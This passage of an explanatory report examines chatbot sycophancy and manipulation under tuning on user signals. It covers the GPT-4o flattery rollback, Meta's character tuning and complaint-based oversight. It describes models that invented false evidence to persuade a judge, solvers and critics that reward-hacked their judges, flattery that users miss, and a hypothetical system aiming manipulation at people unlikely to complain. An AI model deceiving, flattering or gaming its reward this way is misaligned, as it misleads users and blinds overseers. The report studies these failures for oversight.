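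These inventions also became more obvious. When Wei and colleagues had a single version of a model judge claims from different stages of training, it mistook fewer of the later claims for real evidence. But the models became worse at recognizing invented claims as training went on, so some of the falsehoods were probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies.

The sceptical juror's resistance didn't make the prosecutors subtler either. Models trained against an initially undecided juror used false information in 73% of trials, while those trained against the sceptical juror did so in nearly all. But the sceptical juror doubted the defendant's guilt, not the prosecutor's honesty. An optimizer may press harder on a person who is merely hard to convince, whereas a person who penalizes particular tactics discourages their use.

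Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and penalties for misconduct. Training the models to recognize invented claims didn't reliably help on its own.

### Giving the judge some help

One response is to give the judge an assistant that looks for mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with larger models than the earlier experiments used. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family solved mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model decided whether to accept its answers. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't use them in this training.

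When the judge worked alone, it became less reliable as training went on. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to get wrong answers accepted. The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic that attacked each solution before the judge decided. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate much longer, and the solver's best score rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that score and the solver's best without a critic.

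The critic could mislead the judge too. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words on each critique fixed this but also prevented some useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Their judge was an AI system, and people may not benefit as much. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that AI-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics sometimes invent problems. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. In one study it cites, an AI critic helped individual reviewers, but reviewers working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. Debate has helped mainly when the debaters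 know something the judge doesn't.

That condition often holds for ordinary users, who can't see a tool's error message or a product's full description. A critic with access to both could point out the lie before the user rates the reply. But the critic would have to act in the user's interest, and a company that profits from the higher rating has little reason to provide one.

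## Live products tuned on user signals

When a company tunes a live chatbot on its users' reactions, those users rarely have a critic to point out what they missed. OpenAI has described how such tuning led it to release a ChatGPT update so flattering that it withdrew the update within days. Meta has described similar tuning across 15 versions of the language model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

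### The update that flattered too much

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment is that this signal, together with changes to memory and training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. OpenAI's account doesn't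 separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Before the release, three kinds of check gave different answers:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good, but no test required for release tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

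OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease and released the update. It later described this as "the wrong call".

Over the weekend, OpenAI monitored feedback and other signals, and by Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gave the complaints compared with what its own staff saw, but in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* it thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this".

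The update may have tested well and still drawn complaints because an average can hide an unhappy minority. Suppose 90% of users rate the flattering version one point higher than the old one, and 10% rate it three points lower. The average rises by 0.6 points, so the update passes. If one in a hundred of the annoyed users complains publicly, a test on 10,000 people produces 10 complaints, while a release to 500 million produces 500,000. Repetition could matter too, since someone may enjoy the first compliment but find the twentieth ridiculous.

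Amazon kept its Prime pages for years despite complaints, while OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days. One likely reason is that the change was easier for OpenAI, which had an earlier version ready and no revenue that clearly depended on the flattery, whereas clearer pages meant fewer subscribers for Amazon.

The withdrawal fits part of the prediction, because users recognized an overt tactic and their complaints helped get it removed. But OpenAI's staff made the change by hand, and they went back to a less flattering model instead of looking for a subtler one. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before releases and weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The heavier weight raises w in the score formula, which could favor either honesty or flattery that takes longer to annoy people.

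### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts on X from that month. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Some people found GPT-5 less creative, and others found it cold. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common these feelings were.

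These users wanted the version that OpenAI had gone back to three months earlier, when it withdrew the April update. In later tests, that version was still considerably more flattering than GPT-5, though people who missed its warmth may not have seen it as flattery.

Reactance worked in GPT-4o's favor here. People felt that OpenAI had taken away their freedom to choose a model, and they demanded it back. About 52% of the 31 posts that used strongly coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The group is small, but the pattern fits Brehm's theory of reactance.

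The dispute continued for months. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts covered these changes in behaviour as well as access to GPT-4o, and many people doubted that the newer models were an adequate replacement.

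OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be roughly 100,000 people. But the protests had already influenced its successors. OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. In its release notes, OpenAI also credited user feedback for changes to the tone of a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant.

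Within a year, OpenAI faced complaints that ChatGPT was too flattering and complaints that it was too cold. A company trying to minimize complaints might settle on a model that is warm enough for the second group but whose flattery is too subtle for the first to notice. OpenAI's adjustable settings offer a more open solution. Someone who deliberately turns up the warmth knows what they are getting, and it is hard to call the result manipulation if they wouldn't object to it.

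### How users spot flattery and what they do next

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied discussions on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum. They searched for 73 terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

The easiest sign for users to spot was stock praise, such as calling an ordinary question "Beautiful" or "Perfect". Other users ran small experiments. One proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it supported them all. Some pretended to be someone else, asked the same question with a different slant, or compared the answer with another chatbot's. If a model dropped the stock praise, its sycophancy would be harder to notice. Experiments could still reveal it, but few people are likely to try them unless they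 are already suspicious.

Users don't always detect sycophancy reliably. One user recalled that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was objective and that the versions after May were sycophantic, which is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account.

People who noticed the flattery responded in several ways:

- **Changing the instructions:** about 8% of the discussions concerned custom prompts, such as telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning.
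- **Ignoring it:** one user's eyes had learned to skip the compliments.
- **Switching:** some moved to another chatbot that they found more direct.
- **Using it less:** some kept ChatGPT for practical tasks and stopped confiding in it.

They also disagreed about whom to blame. Many thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep people subscribed, and some compared this to social media. Others blamed training on human ratings, or a society that prefers validation to facts. Some blamed users, saying the chatbot reflects their own messages and habits.

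Not everyone who noticed the behaviour objected to it. Noshin and colleagues classed about 9.5% of the discussions as negative about sycophancy and 10% as positive. Some people dealing with trauma or isolation valued the validation, and a self-described mental health practitioner defended it. The percentages are rough because they come from word counts, and the search terms included ordinary words such as "conversation" and "attitude".

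The discussions mostly come from people who noticed the flattery, so they can't show how many others missed it or which kinds of flattery people miss most often. They also don't show how many people stopped using ChatGPT.

Some of these responses could help the flattery persist. A user who tells ChatGPT to stop complimenting them will then be rating replies written under that instruction, and one who switches to a competitor stops rating ChatGPT. Ratings of the default style would then come increasingly from people who enjoy the flattery or don't notice it. The company would still lose the customers who left, but their absence would make the thumbs-up data look better.

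An experiment can include people who didn't notice the influence. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before some of these choices, they talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the participant was already inclined to do. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 59 points.

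Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. A company could easily miss differences this small. Participants also showed no sign of moving against the more sycophantic chatbot's advice out of reactance. Both chatbots slanted their arguments towards the user, so the study tested a large increase in sycophancy and can't show what people would think of a chatbot with none.

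### How Meta made its characters more engaging

Users of Meta's apps can create AI characters and chat with them for entertainment or company. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta improved the underlying model between January 2024 and April 2025. It released the characters widely in July 2024, after seven internal versions, and then deployed eight more. Each version went through roughly the same loop:

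1. Collect recent conversations, filter them for safety and privacy, and pick a varied sample.
2. Have trained annotators compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one.
3. Train reward models to predict the annotators' choices, and smaller models to predict what users will do, such as give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes.
4. Generate several replies to each message and train the chatbot on the ones that score well, then use reinforcement learning to raise its scores further.
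5. Run a seven-day A/B test of the new version against the current one, usually with 10% of users in each group.

Chai Research, which makes the Chai companion app, had published a simpler approach in 2023. It trained a model to predict signs of engagement, such as whether a user would keep talking, then used the predictions to choose among several replies. In its A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer.

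Meta used two main measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of the test period in which people used the characters, so someone active on two of seven days would count as 2/7 if Meta checked daily. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used them at all. Seven of the eight deployed versions improved on the model they replaced. Version 14, for example, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. The largest gain in depth was 19.4%.

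Depth can rise when people leave. Suppose 50 keen users send 20 messages each in a week and 50 casual users send 10, for an average of 15. If a new version annoys half of the casual users so much that they stop sending messages, the average among the remaining users rises by 11% to 16.7, although the total number of messages falls by 17%. Tracking breadth as well as depth would reveal the loss, but only if people leave within the week.

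The gains don't show that the characters became more manipulative. Some came from new features, such as letting users ask characters for images, which raised breadth by 1.7%. People may also have talked for longer because the characters refused fewer harmless requests and stayed in character better.

Version 12 was the clear failure. In its A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. A reward model trained on users' conversations had scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The chatbot had learned to raise its reward model score instead of satisfying users. Meta's team then capped such win rates at 65%. The cap protects engagement, but it may also stop training before the chatbot learns some of the stranger ways to get a high score, including manipulative ones.

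### Why Meta did not train directly on thumbs-up

The models that predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation largely agreed with the annotators about which version was better. But Nie and colleagues found several biases that made these models unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

The most relevant bias is that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night. The team counts these pleasantries as flattery. A model trained on the ratings can therefore learn to associate flattery with approval, even if the user liked the conversation that came before it. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem.

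If they are right, ratings can produce flattery that influences nobody. The prediction depends on tactics surviving because they work on users, but this flattery would score well because it appears when people press the button. Making it subtler wouldn't raise its score, and might lower it by removing phrases that the reward model had learned to score highly. Rewarding continued conversation would presumably have the opposite fault, since a polite goodbye ends the chat while the farewell tactics of companion apps prolong it.

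The other biases also had little to do with manipulation. People rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did reward the final answer, so the model favored long answers over useful questions. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different ratio of positive to negative ratings, so the model could score a reply by its topic. It also gave too much weight to whether the user had seemed happy earlier.

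Meta kept the predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation as additional scores for choosing training examples, while annotators' choices remained the main reward. This let user signals affect which replies the chatbot learned from, but made it harder for the chatbot to exploit flaws in those signals.

Annotators, like the observers in Campbell and Kirmani's sales experiment, may catch things that users miss. But Meta asked them which reply was more engaging, and the two questions it always included were whether a reply refused a harmless request and whether it repeated a stock pattern. An annotator could follow these instructions and still choose a manipulative reply.

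Reddit users relied on stock patterns to spot flattery, and Meta's team worked to reduce such patterns. It tracked overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", and reduced repetitive phrases by 60% in live conversations. It also cut back on emojis after version 12 because too many looked "templated and inauthentic". Meanwhile, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. So the characters became warmer, with fewer of the signs that make warmth look insincere.

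This resembles the predicted shift towards subtlety, but a positive tone isn't necessarily flattery, and the main metrics in *CharacterFlywheel* don't cover flattery or manipulation. The team also removed many of the phrases deliberately, and selection doesn't explain everything that spread. In one experiment, emojis were invisible to the reward model, yet the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

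### Whether sycophancy became subtler

If chatbots had become subtler rather than less sycophantic, open praise would have fallen while less noticeable forms of sycophancy stayed the same or grew. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes explicit praise from implicit affirmation, such as validating users' feelings or accepting how they frame a problem. It also cites evidence that praise and agreement depend on separable mechanisms inside language models, so training could in principle reduce one without the other.

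Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. Another language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies over 20 turns. They counted overt praise, weighted by its strength. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, this weighted count fell from an average of 1.66 per turn with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026).

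GPT-5 pushed back somewhat more than GPT-4o, though it was still more likely to praise users than to challenge them. It was also less likely than GPT-4o to treat delusions as true. Treating a delusion as true is a serious form of accepting the user's framing, so this evidence suggests that GPT-5 was less sycophantic in substance as well as tone.

The comparison used only 14 conversations per model in each interface, and the graders agreed only moderately. Model versions also change without notice. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5, accessed through OpenAI's developer interface, with an earlier test from August and found that the balance of good and bad behaviour had reversed.

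Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind leading chatbots in September 2026. They measured flattery, agreement and the share of arguments that supported what the user was inclined to do. One-sided arguments are probably harder to notice than compliments, so if models were becoming subtler, flattery should have fallen relative to one-sidedness. But none of the three measures has shown a significant trend since 2024. They tested only first replies to questions about economic choices, so they could have missed a change that appears only in long or emotional conversations.

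Google's models don't show a steady trend either. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in the Gemini 2.0 generation to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0, which was statistically indistinguishable from the Gemini 2.0 level.

There is good evidence that GPT-5 flattered people less than GPT-4o, but little evidence that chatbots in general have shifted from open flattery to something subtler. A direct test would need to measure how many users noticed each kind of sycophancy, which none of these comparisons did.

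Companies may still have reasons to make that exchange. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic but rarely cold. Instructing them to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic but also colder. GPT-6-Astra's rate of cold replies rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%. After the protests over GPT-4o, a company might hesitate to accept colder replies.

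People also seem to dislike only some of what researchers call sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that excitement was associated with a better impression of a chatbot, but obsequiousness was not. Tuning on ratings could therefore remove obsequiousness while keeping the excitement.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot ended up less attached to their initial leaning than people who had no chatbot, despite its slant. The more sycophantic chatbot largely removed this moderating effect. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of such differences, and flattery was the worst. These are correlations, but they suggest that a chatbot that stopped praising users but still chose arguments to suit them would affect their decisions almost as much.

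## What complaints can and cannot tell an overseer

Public complaints helped OpenAI recognize that its April 2025 update flattered people too much. If the model had slanted its arguments without flattering users, fewer of them would have noticed anything to complain about. A company or regulator that learns of harm mainly from users' reports, ratings or complaints could therefore miss the tactics most likely to survive optimization.

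Before an overseer can count a complaint, the system must influence a user in a way they would object to. The user must then notice, blame the system and report it, and somebody must record the report where the overseer can find it. Some affected users drop out at each step. If half of them notice, half of those blame the system, half of those report it and half of the reports reach the overseer, the count includes only one affected user in 16.

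### Noticing and blaming

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each read 11 short scenarios with two replies to the same message, one neutral and one containing a conversational dark pattern, and said whether either reply felt manipulative. Recognition varied widely:

| Dark pattern | What the chatbot did | Noticed by (of 34) |
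|---|---|---|
| Simulated intimacy | Turned sexual with a 14-year-old while playing a Disney princess | 31 |
| Brand favoritism | Recommended products when asked which light helps people sleep | 31 |
| False authority | Claimed to be a licensed counselor | 29 |
| Padding | Explained a simple coding bug at great length | 19 |
| Flattery | Gave an inflated guess at the user's IQ | 17 |
| Undisclosed sources | Summarized an article behind a paywall | 15 |

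These counts don't match the paper's overall recognition rate, so only the large differences between patterns are worth relying on. The counts are also probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, where users have no neutral reply for comparison and no interviewer asking about manipulation.

People who missed a pattern often had an innocent explanation for it, such as mistaking flattery for politeness or padding for thoroughness. Some cared only that the chatbot had answered the question, and others trusted it more than their own judgement. In one scenario, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant found this "heart-warming" but felt deceived after reading the neutral reply, which urged the user to see a doctor.

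Participants also disagreed about whom to blame. For the false counselor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. For a reply with invented references, more people blamed the model than the company. Six blamed the user for the flattery, because they thought people shouldn't trust a chatbot so readily. Users who think chatbots are just like that, or who feel foolish for having listened, have little reason to report anything. Some participants recognized a pattern and still preferred the reply that contained it.

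### Reporting and recording

Most measurements of how often victims complain come from consumer fraud. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) draws on three FTC-sponsored surveys conducted between 2005 and 2017. Victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of cases, and this share hardly changed over the 12 years.

| Who received the complaint | Share of victims who complained to them |
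|---|---|
| Seller or manufacturer | 30% |
| Bank, card company or other payment service | About 12% |
| Government body | Under 3% |
| Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles complaints | Just over 2% |

A company that keeps and reads its complaints may therefore see ten times as many as the authorities do. Fraud is an extreme case, but people often don't complain about ordinary purchases either. Best and Andreasen's *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* reports a 1975 survey in which consumers complained about only a third of the problems they perceived.

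Whether people complain depends heavily on the type of harm. Anderson found that 61% of people billed for something they had not agreed to buy complained to someone. About 20% of debt-relief fraud victims went to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, compared with less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. An unexpected charge is hard to explain away, but someone whose diet pills don't work may blame their own willpower. Bad advice from a chatbot is more like the diet pills, since the user can rarely tell how things would have gone without it.

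Surveys like these find only people who know that something went wrong. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, avoided this problem by taking customer records from companies in nine consumer-protection cases and matching them to complaints in a database that pools reports to government agencies and private bodies. The complaint rate ranged from 0.35 to 144 per 1,000 victims across the cases and was lowest where people lost little money.

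In the largest case, 12.3 million people lost roughly $40 to $90 each, and 4,271 complained. In another, 1,801 people lost about $2,800 each on a supposed business opportunity, and 259 complained. The first case had about 6,800 times as many victims but only 16 times as many complaints. An overseer who compared companies by complaints would badly underestimate the difference in the number of victims. Raval also included only cases with at least 150 complaints, so his data leave out frauds that few people reported.

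Some groups complain less than others. After controlling for other characteristics of an area, Raval estimated that complaints relative to victims were 61% lower in an entirely Black area than in one with no Black residents, and 43% lower in an entirely Hispanic area than in one with no Hispanic residents. The gap also appeared among people who had lost thousands of dollars and had a strong reason to find out where to complain, so ignorance of the process probably doesn't explain it. Raval thinks lower social trust is a more likely explanation. Anderson found that better-educated victims were more likely to complain, and in the subscription-page experiments, dark patterns worked better on people with less education. Complaints may therefore be least informative about the people on whom a tactic works best.

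Finally, people may start a complaint and never submit it. Grosz and Raval (2025), in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*, studied a redesign of the FTC's website that made complaints easier to file. Complaints rose by 28%, mainly because more people finished the form. An overseer who saw only the total could have wrongly concluded that fraud had surged.

Even official estimates of unreported harm vary widely. Older Americans reported losing about $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, but the FTC estimated the true figure at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. By that estimate, reports covered between 3% and 24% of the losses.

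### More harm and fewer complaints

Suppose a company replaces one version of a shopping chatbot with another that is harder to see through. The numbers here are invented:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users misled | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Share who notice | 40% | 10% |
| Share of those who complain | 2% | 2% |
| Complaints | 800 | 300 |

If each misled user suffers equally, harm rises by half while complaints fall by 62.5%. An overseer who saw only the complaints would think the company had largely fixed the problem. Version B would produce fewer complaints than version A as long as fewer than about 27% of its misled users noticed.

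The overseer needs to know how many misled users each complaint represents. The number is 125 for version A and 500 for version B. The complaints don't contain this number, and it changes whenever the company changes the chatbot.

### When complaints become a penalty

A developer might respond by lowering a model's training score for each complaint. Version B misleads more people, so it would outscore version A even without this penalty. The penalty has a larger effect when subtlety makes a tactic weaker.

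Suppose version C misleads 90,000 people. If 10% of them notice and 2% of those complain, the company receives 180 complaints. It earns a dollar from each person misled, or $90,000 in total, while an honest version would earn $60,000 and attract no complaints.

| Penalty per complaint | Version A | Version C | Honest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| $20 | $84,000 | $86,400 | $60,000 |
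| $100 | $20,000 | $72,000 | $60,000 |
| $200 | −$60,000 | $54,000 | $60,000 |

With no penalty for complaints, the crude version is the most profitable. With a penalty between about $16 and $167 per complaint, the subtle version is, and above that range honesty is. A $100 penalty would cut complaints by more than three-quarters but would reduce the number of people misled by only a tenth. Without the subtle version, the same penalty would have led the company to choose honesty.

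The company could also reduce complaints without changing the manipulation. It could hide the complaint form, persuade annoyed users that they misunderstood, or refund anyone who writes in. A system that learns who complains could direct its manipulation at people who don't. It wouldn't need to know anyone's race or education, only which cues in users' messages or history predict that they won't complain.

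Keeping some complaints out of training and using them only to check the finished model would help a little. But if developers repeatedly use this check to choose between models, they are again selecting for fewer complaints.

### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings require much less effort than a complaint. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, compared such ratings with the content of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their values with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential". For example, Claude might agree that a user's relatives are spying on them, call their partner toxic, or write a breakup message that the user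 sends unchanged.

The researchers used other Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300, compared with about 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. These rates are low, but at the first rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

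Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated over about a year. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, so a company that relied on ratings would have counted them as successes.

The ratings changed when a conversation contained signs that the distortion had affected the user. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words against their own values or had adopted its value judgements. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote, and regretted it at once. "It wasn't me", one wrote. But users who had come to believe something false still rated the conversation above average. Most of those who acted on such beliefs kept believing them, even after ending relationships or losing money.

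One would expect this gap if complaints depend on users noticing a problem. A user can see that a message has caused a row, but not that their own belief is false. But part of the gap comes from the method. The researchers often identified distorted actions by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are less likely to give a thumbs-up. They could also detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to voice it, so someone who quietly regretted a message a month later would have seemed satisfied.

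Many of these conversations may not involve manipulation. Users usually asked for a verdict or a script, and Anthropic stresses that they gave up their judgement voluntarily. Those who wrote "you made me do stupid things" plausibly objected to the influence once they understood it, but a person who wants help with wording and likes the result doesn't object.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would discourage such replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering ones, then chose among them using a standard reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't change the rate of disempowering ones much. Unlike users, who seemed to like disempowering replies, the reward model didn't favor them, but training with it wouldn't have removed them either.

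Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become more prone to them, or users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. Users may also have had fewer ordinary failures to report as the models improved, which would make the remaining problems a larger share of the feedback. Because users choose what to rate, the data can't separate these explanations.

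### What complaints are good for

Complaints still reveal some failures faster than anything else. Users objected to ChatGPT's flattery within days, although the model had passed OpenAI's tests. Users can report harms that developers did not think to test for.

Even a tiny complaint rate can produce enough reports to start an investigation. The largest case in Raval's data had the lowest rate but still produced thousands of complaints. If a chatbot misled 12 million people and they complained at the same rate, they would file about 4,200 reports. Someone would have to find those reports among all the others, but an investigator may need only a few detailed reports of the same trick to know where to look.

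Complaints can be useful even when they arrive late, as when Amazon customers finally noticed months of Prime charges. Hidden manipulation is most likely to produce complaints when people can see its outcome and trace that outcome to the system.

Complaints can rise without manipulation. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, many people complained about losing a model that flattered them more. An overseer can use the number of complaints to gauge how upset people are, but people can be upset by a change that is good for them.

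### Laws that depend on someone noticing

The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative and deceptive techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only when these cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that supervises the market. A user who hasn't noticed a tactic has no grounds to complain about it, though authorities can also investigate on their own initiative.

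The harm requirement makes such cases difficult to prove in advance. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study from March 2026, points out that researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment. They can show that a chatbot changes what people do with a small bonus, but a regulator must then argue that the chatbot would do serious damage outside the laboratory. Complaints from people who have already suffered such damage would be more direct evidence.

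The EU amended the Act in 2026, on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley. The amendments kept the ban on manipulation and added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the added bans start on 2 December 2026. The amendments also postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. That role could matter more here than the new bans if the office uses its powers to inspect systems that nobody has complained about.

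According to Lewis Silkin (2026), the amendments didn't postpone the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's test of a label suggests that telling them will do little to help them notice manipulation.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, relies less on users. It prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. Users can complain to a national coordinator, but even if no one complains, the largest platforms and search engines must assess the risks they create, pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. A chatbot that is neither a platform nor a search engine may fall outside these duties.

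The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. Leszczyńska explains in *Defining the Boundaries of Marketing Influence* that the FTC considers a practice unfair if it causes significant harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Significant harm mostly means financial or physical harm, and emotional harm usually doesn't count. People who sue a company themselves under state unfair-practices laws must show an economic loss. A companion app that made users feel guilty about leaving would be hard to challenge under these rules unless it also cost them money or deceived them.

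Leszczyńska suggests using public opinion to help decide what is unfair. In her experiment, a representative sample of Americans judged practices such as nagging by a dating app. They rated practices that could harm people's privacy as less acceptable than harmless ones, and they condemned some practices whether or not any harm followed. This method doesn't depend on victims noticing a tactic, because researchers explain it to the people judging it, but someone has to discover the tactic first.

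US authorities still rely heavily on consumer complaints. Raval, who was an FTC economist when he wrote his paper, says policymakers use complaints to learn about companies' practices and decide whether those companies are breaking the law. Agencies also need staff to follow up on complaints. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy coalition, found that fraud and scam complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose 181% in 2025. The coalition accuses the Trump administration of dismantling the agency.

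### Randomized comparisons

A company could learn more than it can from complaints by randomly giving some users a model tuned on user signals and others the same model without that tuning. It could then compare outcomes that matter to users, such as refunds, debts or the accuracy of their beliefs, without relying on anyone to notice or report manipulation.

The company would have to maintain a second model, and detecting small effects requires a lot of users. Detecting a rise in the refund rate from 5% to 6% would take about 8,000 users in each group, and a rise from 5% to 5.1% would take nearly 770,000. The test would also miss any manipulation the two models share and any harm that nobody measures. A difference wouldn't prove manipulation, since a chatbot that gives better advice could also change what people buy.

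The DeepMind study shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Its 10,101 participants considered a public policy, a pair of investments or a pair of food supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side, while others read information cards that favored one side. On policy and investments, the model generally changed people's beliefs more than the cards did. People who talked to it about investments were also more likely to stake part of a bonus on the option they chose. The results for supplements were mixed, and on one measure a version of the model did worse than the cards.

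The experiment compared a persuasive model with cards, not with another chatbot, so it measures the effect of talking to a persuasive model. To study selection, an overseer would need to compare models before and after tuning on user signals.

### Reading the conversations

Outside auditors could look for manipulation in a sample of conversations, including those of satisfied users. They would need access to private messages, which is a serious intrusion on privacy. Sharma and colleagues reduced this intrusion by having software classify conversations and summarize groups of them, so that no researcher read an individual user's messages. In their checks, more than 95% of the software's ratings came within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard, because the scale has only four levels and an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one.

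Auditors who count manipulative tactics may also be measuring the wrong thing. In the DeepMind study, two versions of the model had the same hidden goal. One was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, while the other was given no such instructions and was told not to deceive people. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs about policy or got them to sign a petition.

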